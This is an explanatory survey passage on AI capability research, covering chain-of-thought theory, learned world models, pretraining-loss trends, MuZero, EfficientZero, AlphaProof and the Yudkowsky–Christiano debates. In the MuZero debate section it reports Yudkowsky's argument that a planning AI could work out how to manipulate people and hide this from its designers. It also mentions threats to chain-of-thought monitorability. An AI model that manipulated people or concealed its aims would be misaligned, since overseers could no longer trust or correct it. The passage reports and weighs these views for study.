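A model can work around its fixed number of layers by writing down its intermediate steps. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how showing a model worked examples with their reasoning, or just adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, improves its answers to mathematical and common-sense problems. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, and the next token goes through all the layers again. An answer that follows 200 tokens of working can therefore depend on a chain of up to 19,200 layers instead of 96.

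In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer answering at once can solve only problems that a very shallow kind of circuit can solve. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that such circuits cannot track a ball hidden under one of five cups through arbitrarily long sequences of moves. If so, any transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering at once, will fail to locate the ball once the shuffle is long enough.

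The task becomes easy if the transformer can write down the ball's position after each move. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows that the gain depends on the number of written steps. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of states, including the shuffling of the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable (polynomial) time.

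These theorems show what a transformer could do with the right weights, but they don't guarantee that training will find those weights. They also assume the model has room for all its working, while a real model has a limited context window. Still, they show that having a fixed number of layers does not, in principle, prevent transformers from thinking for long enough. Developers may also be changing how models use their layers. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its vectors through the same layers repeatedly.

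Writing out steps does less to overcome the limit Byrnes saw in fixed weights. A model can write down a new concept and use it as long as the notes stay in its context, and models that solve long-open mathematical problems have clearly gone more than a couple of steps beyond familiar ideas. But the model's weights don't change, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for long-term memory storage. For each new task, the model has to work out the concept again from its notes, which uses up some of its layers. So Byrnes was probably wrong that new ideas have to enter the weights before a model can build on them, but right that a transformer with fixed weights does not accumulate understanding as a person does.

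### Imitation or an internal model of the world

Another objection, which applies to text prediction at any scale, is that a system might learn which words follow which, and so produce convincing text, without representing anything the words are about. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021) called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the best-known name for this view.

The objection is hard to test on natural text, because nobody can list everything a model would have to represent. Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues therefore used the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). They trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from randomly generated games, without giving it the rules or any information about the board. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%. To check that it had not memorised games, they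 trained a second network only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. It still made almost no illegal predictions in games that began with the fourth.

They then used a second, small network to read the state of each square from the first network's internal vectors, with an error rate of under 2%. That alone might be a coincidence, so they altered the vectors to correspond to a board with one disc flipped. The first network's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The network had built a representation of the board and was using it to predict moves, although it had only seen lists of moves.

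Keyon Vafa, Justin Chen and colleagues (2024) reported a less impressive result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models nearly always gave legal turns and could find good routes between places they had not seen paired in training. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions contained streets that do not exist, some crossing over others at impossible angles. When the researchers forced a model trained on efficient routes to take occasional detours, it often failed to reach the destination, although a correct map would have allowed it to find another way.

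The Othello experiment shows that learning to predict sequences can produce more than surface imitation. The Manhattan experiment shows that a network can predict almost perfectly and still have a badly wrong internal map. The difference may lie partly in the training data, since random games include many odd positions, while efficient taxi routes rarely show what happens after a wrong turn. A language model trained on the web would probably have better internal models of things that people describe from many angles than of things they mention only in passing. Both experiments used networks trained on a single narrow subject, and neither measured how much of the world GPT-3 represented.

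### Pretraining loss in 2026

For several years companies kept the losses of their leading models secret, so outsiders could only guess whether the curve had continued. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that techniques such as reinforcement learning mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor. Gwern's view is similar, but Pachocki had access to the results.

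The figures measure how well each model, before any later training, predicts a fixed set of OpenAI's own computer code. The news summary *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40%, and 47%, respectively. Yang Liang (2026) reports on the Chinese news site DoNews that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics appeared as the loss fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects more at 0.68 to 0.70.

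Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), leaving out the figure for an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The 2020 scaling law would not predict this acceleration from steady growth in computation, because if computation grows by the same factor every year, the predicted fall in loss gets slightly smaller each year.

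One explanation for the drop is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research that improves them. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that solving the problem let it benefit all at once from two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing power. That fits the long flat stretch before the drop, and it would make the new rate temporary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the set of test code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the drop.

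The record shows that pretraining was still bringing improvements. Because it plots loss against time, it is weaker evidence about scaling in the strict sense, which means using bigger training runs for the same design. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training computation, which would help to separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods.

The flat stretch is also the best evidence that loss doesn't capture every gain in capability. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 for overall capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The research organisation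 Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, found that progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a test that allows a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code.

A low loss therefore makes a model a better starting point, and at OpenAI the largest improvements in loss came with striking new abilities. But a low loss does not show that the model can use its knowledge over a long task, remember what it did last week or pursue a goal. It also does not show which abilities will appear. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

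This matters because Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but prefer other proposals. They list difficulties that Pachocki admits in his post, including that companies' figures are hard to compare and that nobody knows how low the loss can go. They add that companies could game the limit. For example, a model that never used the letter "z" could be extremely capable but have a very high loss on ordinary text.

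Jared Kaplan, who worked on the scaling laws and GPT-3 and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, responded by publishing his company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. A company that stopped pretraining at an agreed loss could still make its models more capable, and possibly more dangerous, by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

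## MuZero: planning with a learned model

MuZero learned from the results of its own moves, whereas GPT-3 learned from text that people had written. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and the Japanese board game shogi. AlphaZero chose its moves by searching through possible continuations, using rules its programmers had given it to work out the position each move led to. Few practical problems come with complete rules. For example, nobody can give a kitchen robot a program that computes exactly how a wet plate will slide. MuZero learns a substitute for the rules from experience and uses it to plan.

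### Three functions

MuZero's neural network consists of three functions, which DeepMind trained together:

- The representation function, h, turns recent observations into a hidden state, a block of numbers that summarises the current situation. In an Atari video game, the observations are the last 32 screen images and the actions that led to them.
- The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action. It calculates the reward the action would earn at once and the hidden state that would follow.
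- The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and calculates a policy, which is a probability for each action, and a value, which is an estimate of the total reward still to come. In a board game, the value is a prediction of who will win.

In symbols, with s for a hidden state, a for an action, r for a reward, p for a policy and v for a value:

s = h(observations)

r, next s = g(s, a)

p, v = f(s)

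MuZero runs the representation function once per move. It can then follow any imagined sequence of actions by applying the dynamics function repeatedly, without interacting with the real game.

MuZero's network is trained only to predict rewards, policies and values from the hidden state, so the state doesn't have to resemble the screen or the board. It can leave out anything that doesn't affect those predictions, such as the colour of a wall.

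### Searching before each move

MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined situations starting from the present one. In each simulation, MuZero starts at the root and picks actions until it picks one it has not yet tried from the state it has reached. The dynamics function then calculates the reward and the next hidden state, and the prediction function calculates that new state's policy and value. MuZero adds the rewards along the path to the value at its end and uses the total to update the average result of every action on the path.

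At each state, the search picks the action with the highest score:

score = Q + P × √N ÷ (1 + n) × c

- Q is the action's average result so far, or 0 if the search has not tried it.
- P is the probability the policy gives the action.
- n is the number of times the search has tried the action from this state, and N is the number of times it has tried all the actions from this state put together.
- c is 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) ÷ 19,652), which starts at 1.25 and has only reached 1.29 after 800 tries.

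The first part of the score is higher for actions that have turned out well. The second is higher for actions that the network rates as promising but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the action.

Suppose a player in a maze can go left or right. Left leads straight to a coin worth 0.2 and then to a dead end. Right leads to an empty corridor with a treasure worth 0.8 at the far end. MuZero has learned enough from earlier games to predict these rewards, but its policy still slightly prefers left, with a probability of 0.6 against 0.4. Five simulations would go like this:

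| Simulation | Score for left | Score for right | Choice | Total for the path | New average for that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Left | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | Left | 0.2 + 0 + 0 = 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | Right | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.03 | Right | 0 + 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.03 | Right | 0 + 0.8 + 0 + 0 = 0.8 | 0.73 |

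Both scores start at 0, and the example breaks the tie in favor of the action with the higher probability. The first simulation goes left and finds the coin, and the prediction function overestimates the reward beyond it at 0.2. In the second simulation, the score for left is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 ÷ 2 × 1.25, or 0.78, so the search goes left again. It finds the dead end one step past the coin, which lowers the average for left to 0.3. The score for right is now higher, only because the search has not tried it yet. The third simulation goes right, where the prediction function estimates that 0.6 lies ahead. The fourth and fifth reach the treasure.

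The search has now tried left twice and right three times. MuZero picks its real move at random in proportion to these counts, so it goes right with a probability of 60%, up from 40% under its policy alone. Later in training, it favours the most-tried action more strongly.

The example leaves out two details. In Atari games, where scores can run into the hundreds of thousands, MuZero rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1. It also multiplies each reward by 0.997 for every step it lies in the future, so later rewards count slightly less.

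### The three-part loss

MuZero stores the games it plays and learns from them. From each position it samples, it runs the dynamics function through the next five actions it took in that game and compares its predictions at every step with three targets. The reward target is the reward the game gave, and the policy target is the proportion of simulations the search spent on each action. The value target in a board game is the final result. In an Atari game, it is the reward from the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of the reward after that.

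The loss that training reduces is

loss = sum over the steps of (reward error + value error + policy error) + a penalty on large weights

In the maze, the policy gave left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4, while the search gave left 0.4 and right 0.6. The policy error is −(0.4 × ln 0.6 + 0.6 × ln 0.4), or about 0.75, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.67 if the policy learned to match the search. GPT-3 was trained to minimise the same kind of loss, with tokens instead of actions. If the network had valued the starting position at 0.5 and the player went on to collect 0.8, the value error would be 0.3 squared, or 0.09. Schrittwieser and colleagues used squared errors like this for board games and a different measure, which they found more stable, for Atari.

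MuZero learns without human games or expert moves. Its search usually chooses better actions than the policy alone, so training the policy to imitate the search improves the policy, and the next search starts from that improved policy.

### Results in Go and Atari

In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength while doing less computation for each position it considered. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. The only information it received about the rules was which moves were legal in the current position on the board. For positions further ahead in its search, it had to learn which moves were possible, what each one led to and when the game was over.

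The Atari tests used 57 games. Researchers compare agents on these games using a human-normalised score, in which 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a human tester. In Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the human 30.5 and MuZero 864. MuZero beat random play by 862 points and the human beat it by about 29, which gives MuZero a normalised score of 2,999%.

| Agent | Frames of play per game | Median score | Mean score |
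|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

R2D2 and LASER were the best earlier agents, and neither planned with a model. MuZero's median score was only modestly better than R2D2's, but its lead was clearer when experience was limited. The Reanalyze version learns more from each game by searching old positions again with the latest network, which gives better training targets than the original search did.

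MuZero's twenty billion frames per game amount to more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The human testers had about two hours to practise.

The median also doesn't show that MuZero failed completely at some games. It scored below the human tester in six of the 57 games. It scored 0% in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, 3% in Pitfall and 22% in Private Eye, and did worse than random play in Solaris and Skiing. A player of Montezuma's Revenge has to climb down ladders and jump over a skull in the right order before earning any points. An agent that never happens to complete that sequence never receives a reward. Its model then predicts a reward of zero for everything, so the search can't tell which actions are better, however many simulations it runs.

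### How much did the planning matter?

How much MuZero gains from extra search depends on the game. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained program up to ten seconds per move instead of the tenth of a second it had used in training. MuZero kept getting stronger with more time, at the same rate as AlphaZero searching with the true rules. On Atari, performance levelled off at about 100 simulations per move and then fell slightly. MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which means following its policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues attributed the difference between Go and Atari to the learned model, which was probably less accurate in Atari games.

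On Atari, the search helped mainly during training. A version of MuZero trained with a standard method that learns the value of each action directly, instead of with search, learned Ms. Pacman more slowly and finished with a much lower score. With only six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions, MuZero learned to play Ms. Pacman effectively, and it did much better with more simulations. By the end of training, the policy seems to have learned most of what the search could add.

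### A general method and separate networks

DeepMind used nearly the same algorithm for every game but trained a separate network for each. The settings that changed were mostly practical, such as the number of simulations per move, which was 800 in board games and 50 in Atari. For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate games and 16 to learn from them, compared with 32 and 8 for each Atari game.

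The Go network takes a 19-by-19 board as input and outputs a probability for each point and for passing, so it cannot output a chess move. The Atari games share a screen format and a set of 18 joystick actions, so a single network could in principle have learned all of them, but Schrittwieser and colleagues did not try this.

MuZero also did not handle games with hidden information, such as poker, and its dynamics function gave only one outcome for each action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2022 extension that accounts for chance by adding a separate random step between the agent's action and the next state. *EfficientZero V2* (2024), another later version, covers continuous control, in which an action is a quantity such as how far to turn a joint. Other researchers have used MuZero outside games, to control video compression and to decide where a program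 stores its data in memory.

### What the learned model contains

Researchers call MuZero's model value equivalent because it has to predict only rewards, policies and values correctly. Suppose that opening a door leads half the time to a room where the player can expect a further reward of 0.2, and half the time to one where the player can expect 0.8. A model in which the door always leads to one imaginary room worth 0.5 misrepresents the building but still gives the correct average, so a planner that uses only the average will make the same choice as it would with an accurate model.

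The formal definition starts from a set of policies and a set of value functions. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains, a model qualifies if it gives the same values as the real environment for everything in those sets. Fewer models qualify as the sets grow, and in the limit only the true one does. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops a looser version that checks only policies' actual long-run values, so more models qualify. It uses this version to analyse MuZero's training.

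This saves a great deal of effort because the model can be much smaller than a full simulation of the game. But a model that is accurate for the way an agent plays now can mislead it about different ways of playing, which planning is meant to find. Suppose the player in the example finds a better way through the first room, raising that room's value from 0.2 to 0.6. The door is now worth 0.7, but the imaginary room is still worth 0.5 until the agent trains again.

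*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and Oliehoek, 2023) found that, in practice, MuZero's model was poor at evaluating unseen policies, which limited how far planning could improve on the current policy. The selection rule partly hides this weakness because P pushes the search towards actions to which the policy already gives high probability, so most simulations stay where the model is more accurate.

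In a second experiment, described in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero on small-board Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku and three Atari games. They added a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture. In the board games, the pictures stayed accurate for several imagined moves and became blurry by about the twentieth. In the Atari games, errors appeared sooner, especially in small moving objects. The ball disappeared from the pictures of Breakout, and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurred. These networks were small and had extra training objectives, so DeepMind's originals may have made somewhat different errors.

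The Gomoku player's search also continued past the end of the game. In one search tree, White completed a row of five after Black had already won. The predicted winner did not change, and the predicted values generally stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end.

Guei and colleagues also looked at why such an unreliable model is good enough for superhuman play. In Go, some values were too high and others too low, so averaging over many simulations cancelled much of the error. In Pong, the errors did not cancel but stopped growing. However, with thousands of simulations per move, play got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, though it continued to improve in both board games.

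### Is reward enough?

In 2021 David Silver, one of MuZero's creators, and three other reinforcement learning researchers, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, argued in *Reward is enough* that training by reward could in principle produce general intelligence. They observed that a rich environment makes many abilities useful for a single goal. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels away. They proposed that perception, language and social skills could all arise this way in an agent that learns to maximise its reward. They doubted that learning from a fixed collection of data would be enough, since recordings of squirrels gathering nuts are unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut-harvesting machine.

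In the first section's terms, this treats reinforcement learning as a route to AGI by scaling, with richer environments and more powerful agents.

The main objection to "Reward is enough" is that learning from reward could work in principle and still be hopelessly slow. A reward is a single number that shows an agent how well it did but not what it should have done instead, and in many environments it is nearly always zero. Evolution produced intelligence with no teacher except survival and reproduction, but it took billions of years and an entire planet. AIXI, the ideal agent in Legg and Hutter's theory, learns from only observations and rewards, but it needs unlimited computation. "Reward is enough" offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, but conjectures that powerful agents in complex environments would learn fast enough in practice.

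MuZero's Atari scores can support either side of the debate. It learned from reward alone to outscore the human tester in 51 games, but it needed ten years of play for each of them, and it learned nothing useful where rewards were too rare. In a fast simulator, ten years of play may take only twelve hours, as it did for MuZero. No such simulator exists for running a company or treating a patient, so the amount of practice needed is a much stronger objection there.

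### EfficientZero: Atari in two hours

In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns from far less experience. They tested it on a benchmark that allows 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari games. Each step covers four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or roughly two hours of play, per game, though people often describe it as 100,000 frames.

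EfficientZero makes three changes to MuZero. The most important gives the dynamics function more to learn from. MuZero trains this function only through rewards, values and policies, which carry little information. EfficientZero also trains it by comparing the hidden state it predicts for the next step with the one the representation function calculates from the real next screen. Each comparison involves hundreds of numbers instead of a few.

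EfficientZero's second change is to predict the total reward over the next several steps, so that it does not have to predict exactly when a reward will arrive. When a Pong player misses the ball, for example, it is easy to see that a point is lost but hard to tell at which step the score will change.

The third change is in how EfficientZero learns from old games. The agent has so little experience that it has to reuse games it played when it was much weaker, and the rewards in them understate what it could earn now. EfficientZero therefore uses fewer real rewards from older games and estimates the rest by running a new search with the current network.

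| Agent, after two hours of play per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 23% | 56% |
| SPR, the best earlier method | 42% | 70% |
| EfficientZero | 109% | 194% |
| EfficientZero without the first change | 34% | 88% |
| EfficientZero without the second change | 55% | 148% |
| EfficientZero without the third change | 84% | 147% |

Ye and colleagues called this the first superhuman performance on Atari with so little data. The claim is fair for the median game but not for the whole set, since EfficientZero beat the human tester in only 14 of the 26 games. Breakout, where it scored over 1,400%, contributed 55 of the 194 percentage points in its mean score. It scored about 5% in Frostbite, 2% in Seaquest and almost nothing in Private Eye.

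The first change trained the model to predict the next observation as well as the reward, which is closer to how GPT-3 learns. Removing it cut the median by more than two-thirds, so most of the improvement depended on it. This matters for *Reward is enough* because it suggests that when experience is scarce, reward works much better combined with prediction than alone.

### "More like Mu Zero"

The September 2021 discussion that compared GPT-3 with MuZero was an online question session with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AGI would by default kill everyone. In the edited transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he predicts that people will end up with a model that nobody understands and that would be deadly if anyone made it more powerful. An anonymous participant found this possible but not very plausible. The participant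 wrote that GPT would not "kill us all" with any amount of computing power, and that even a GPT with the senses of a self-driving car seemed too limited.

Yudkowsky replied that AlphaZero and MuZero improve with more computing power, that GPT-3 "doesn't scale", and that this was why he expected an AGI to "look more like Mu Zero". The two therefore agreed that a bigger GPT-3 was not the danger, but disagreed about whether that was reassuring.

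Yudkowsky's statement that GPT-3 does not scale seems to conflict with the smooth fall in its loss as OpenAI added computation. It also seems to conflict with his remark earlier in the same session about how fast simple systems that generalise improve with more computing power. He may have meant that a trained GPT-3 did a fixed amount of computation for each token, while a trained MuZero could search for longer. He also wrote elsewhere that a GPT-like system would not reach superintelligence without changes that allowed something like deliberate thought inside it. If he meant this kind of search, DeepMind's results support him for Go and count against him for Atari, where extra search soon stopped helping. More search helps a planner only as far as its model is accurate, and the real world is harder to model than an Atari game such as Ms. Pacman.

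Yudkowsky's view of danger also depended on planning. In the same discussion, he argued that a system which models consequences and searches through them could invent ways to manipulate people without having seen an example, by working out that they would succeed. Another participant thought this would depend on the goals the designers gave the system, and that the designers would notice attempts at manipulation while it was still weak. Yudkowsky expected training at that stage to fail once the system became more capable, because it could then also work out that it should hide what it was doing.

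MuZero is a poor example of this danger. It finds moves that nobody showed it, but He and colleagues found that its model is least reliable for strategies unlike its own. Yudkowsky's argument would better fit a planner whose model stayed accurate for unfamiliar strategies.

### The dispute over EfficientZero

Two months later, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero in a debate about how AI would transform the world. His opponent, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, expected fairly steady progress in fields where many people were already working. Yudkowsky thought a decisive advance could come suddenly, from a line of research that few people had worked on.

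Yudkowsky wrote that EfficientZero, if the result was real, seemed to be "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to present-day AI. He thought that learning a model and searching it was the most AGI-like part of the field, and DeepMind had put substantial effort into it. Yet a small academic group appeared to have made it far more efficient in one step. He argued that if such a jump could happen at the frontier of the most important research, it could also happen with AGI.

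MuZero Reanalyze used 500 times as many frames as EfficientZero (200 million against 400,000), but it also reached far higher scores. A fair comparison would measure how much play MuZero needs to reach EfficientZero's score, which nobody had done. Gwern Branwen extrapolated from a graph and estimated that MuZero would need about four times as much play as EfficientZero. Yudkowsky had at first supposed that the improvement was between tenfold and a hundredfold, and he agreed that a fourfold gain over two years did not challenge Christiano's view.

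Christiano had two other reasons for not being surprised. First, hardly anyone had been trying to make systems learn Atari in two hours, a benchmark with almost no economic value. SPR, rather than MuZero, had held the record. It predicted future hidden states but did not search, while MuZero searched but predicted less. Christiano thought combining the two was obvious, and that academics had probably not done it because MuZero was hard to build. Second, a fourfold improvement was in line with earlier progress, since he guessed that the previous two years had brought improvements of about two and four times.

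Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that DeepMind was trying to build AGI and had treated both Atari and efficient learning as important. If steady progress is supposed to come from people working directly towards AGI, the fact that DeepMind left such an easy gain to others counts against Christiano's theory. Christiano answered that DeepMind had published only two blog posts about Atari in four years and was not very interested in learning a game in two hours.

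Further evidence mostly supported Christiano. On the second day of the exchange, he pointed to *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), a new paper in which DeepMind researchers added a similar kind of prediction to MuZero. He read its results as roughly a twofold gain from combining MuZero with SPR, in harder environments than Atari. Beth Barnes, who also took part in the debate, said a friend at DeepMind had told her that the company tried the idea earlier but put it aside because it didn't help when data was plentiful. At the end of November, Yudkowsky conceded the point, telling Christiano "you win a Bayes point", meaning that Christiano's theory had predicted the evidence better. He added that progress that comes in jumps also looks slow most of the time, so a theory like his would lose small points in most weeks and win them back once every year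 or two.

### What each side predicted

Christiano claimed that, in general, when a goal is obviously valuable, many people work on it, and progress then comes in many small steps. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, would be extremely valuable. He therefore predicted that it would come from a field with more people and money than language models had in 2021. As an example of what would prove him wrong, he said he would be surprised if the EfficientZero paper turned out to be crucial to making robots work.

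Christiano would have been right if investors had put billions into MuZero-style agents and those had led to AGI, because he had not predicted that GPT-3's design would win. He also expected earlier, weaker AI systems to be very valuable, mainly for speeding up AI research, so the investment would come years before AGI. He was not certain, and gave a 30% chance that the world economy would double in a single year without first having doubled over four years.

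Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would resemble MuZero more than GPT-3, but allowed that its immediate ancestor might be something few people had worked on. He compared this to an investor who wanted fast animals and so copied cheetahs and falcons, ignoring early humans because they were slower. Humans became the fastest animals only when they were clever enough to build vehicles, and by then they already dominated the planet. Similarly, general intelligence might look unprofitable beside specialised machines until very late, and he expected it to have little effect on the economy before then. He also doubted that a larger GPT would do real science, because he thought that science needs new concepts and questions and that GPT-3 only recombined sentences at a shallow level.

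Christiano found the analogy misleading. Early humans could not help evolution design better cheetahs, but a mediocre AI system can help engineers design better robots and AI, so it would be valuable long before it was the best robot. This is the strongest point on his side, because the difference bears directly on investment.

However, a reader of the exchange found a weakness in his own theory: its prediction depends on how broadly one defines a field. When the Wright brothers flew in 1903, many people were working on flight if balloons and airships count, but few were working on aeroplanes. After any surprise, someone could protect the theory by saying that the particular technique had been neglected. Christiano replied that a new technique usually starts out worse than the old one and takes work to overtake it. In a field with a lot at stake, people notice and invest before that happens,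 so an observer would see it coming. That makes the theory testable if somebody writes down the field's definition beforehand.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did make one precise bet. In early 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16%. The stake was one "bit" of credit, which a forecaster gains over a rival by giving twice the probability to something that happens. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

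## AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1: language models trained by trial and error

A DeepMind system called AlphaProof helped earn a score one point short of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a year before AI systems reached gold-medal scores there. It combined a transformer, pretrained on text as GPT-3 was, with a tree search descended from AlphaZero's. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a simpler approach, in which a language model was trained by reward without tree search.

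DeepMind had already partly combined the two designs in Gato (2022), a single transformer trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind converted joystick presses and arm movements into tokens, and Gato learned to predict the next action the way GPT-3 learned to predict the next word. Most of its control examples came from specialist agents that had learned their tasks by reinforcement learning. Gato showed that one set of weights could handle both language and control, but it learned only by imitation, so it could not discover better strategies by trial and error.

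### AlphaProof: a proof as a game

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof treats mathematics as a one-player game. The game takes place in Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean displays what the player may assume and what remains to be proved. A move is a tactic, a short command such as "let p be the smallest prime factor of n! + 1". Lean either rejects the tactic or displays the new position, and AlphaProof wins when nothing remains to be proved. Lean does not accept a proof with gaps, so no human has to judge whether the argument holds.

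AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3. Given a position in a proof, it suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search uses these outputs much as MuZero's search does, but it runs each tactic in Lean to get the next position.

AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, AlphaProof has to prove them all, but only the part with the longest proof counts towards the score. Suppose one tactic would leave parts that need 1 and 7 more steps, while another would leave parts that need 4 and 4. Both options need eight more steps in total, but the uneven split scores −7 and the even one −4. Training therefore favours breaking a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

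DeepMind first pretrained AlphaProof's network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then trained it to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean. Reinforcement learning came next and needed a very large number of problems. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but each theorem is a new starting position, and people had written relatively few in Lean. DeepMind therefore used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems, producing some 80 million Lean statements. The translations did not have to be faithful. If the translator left out the word "positive" and made a true statement false, AlphaProof could still learn by disproving it.

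This stage took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. AlphaProof could also use a great deal of computation on each new problem:

| Computation per problem | Past olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 chip-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 chip-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, with extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
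| 500 chip-days, with extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The olympiad problems exclude geometry, and the Putnam is a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. Extending the search from two minutes to twelve hours, a factor of 360, raises scores by 10 to 12 percentage points. For the extra training in the last two rows, DeepMind generated many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof practised on them by reinforcement learning before returning to the original. It therefore changed its weights while in use, which few systems do, though only to solve the problems it was working on.

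At the 2024 olympiad, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then solved three of the five problems, including the hardest of the year, which only five human contestants had solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points.

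AlphaProof took two to three days to find each of its solutions, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems. It also failed to solve either of the combinatorics problems, which involve counting and arranging things. On past olympiads, even with the extra training, it solved about three-quarters of the number theory problems but a fifth of those in combinatorics.

### DeepSeek-R1: comparing answers to the same question

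*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it by giving a pretrained language model problems whose answers a program could check. The model had to write out its reasoning and then an answer. It received a reward if the answer matched the known solution or, for programming problems, if the code passed a set of tests. It received a further reward for using the right format, but the rewards did not depend on whether the reasoning looked sensible.

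The training method, group relative policy optimization, samples several answers to the same question and compares them. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the question is what remainder 7 to the power of 100 leaves when divided by 5, and the model writes four answers in the correct format:

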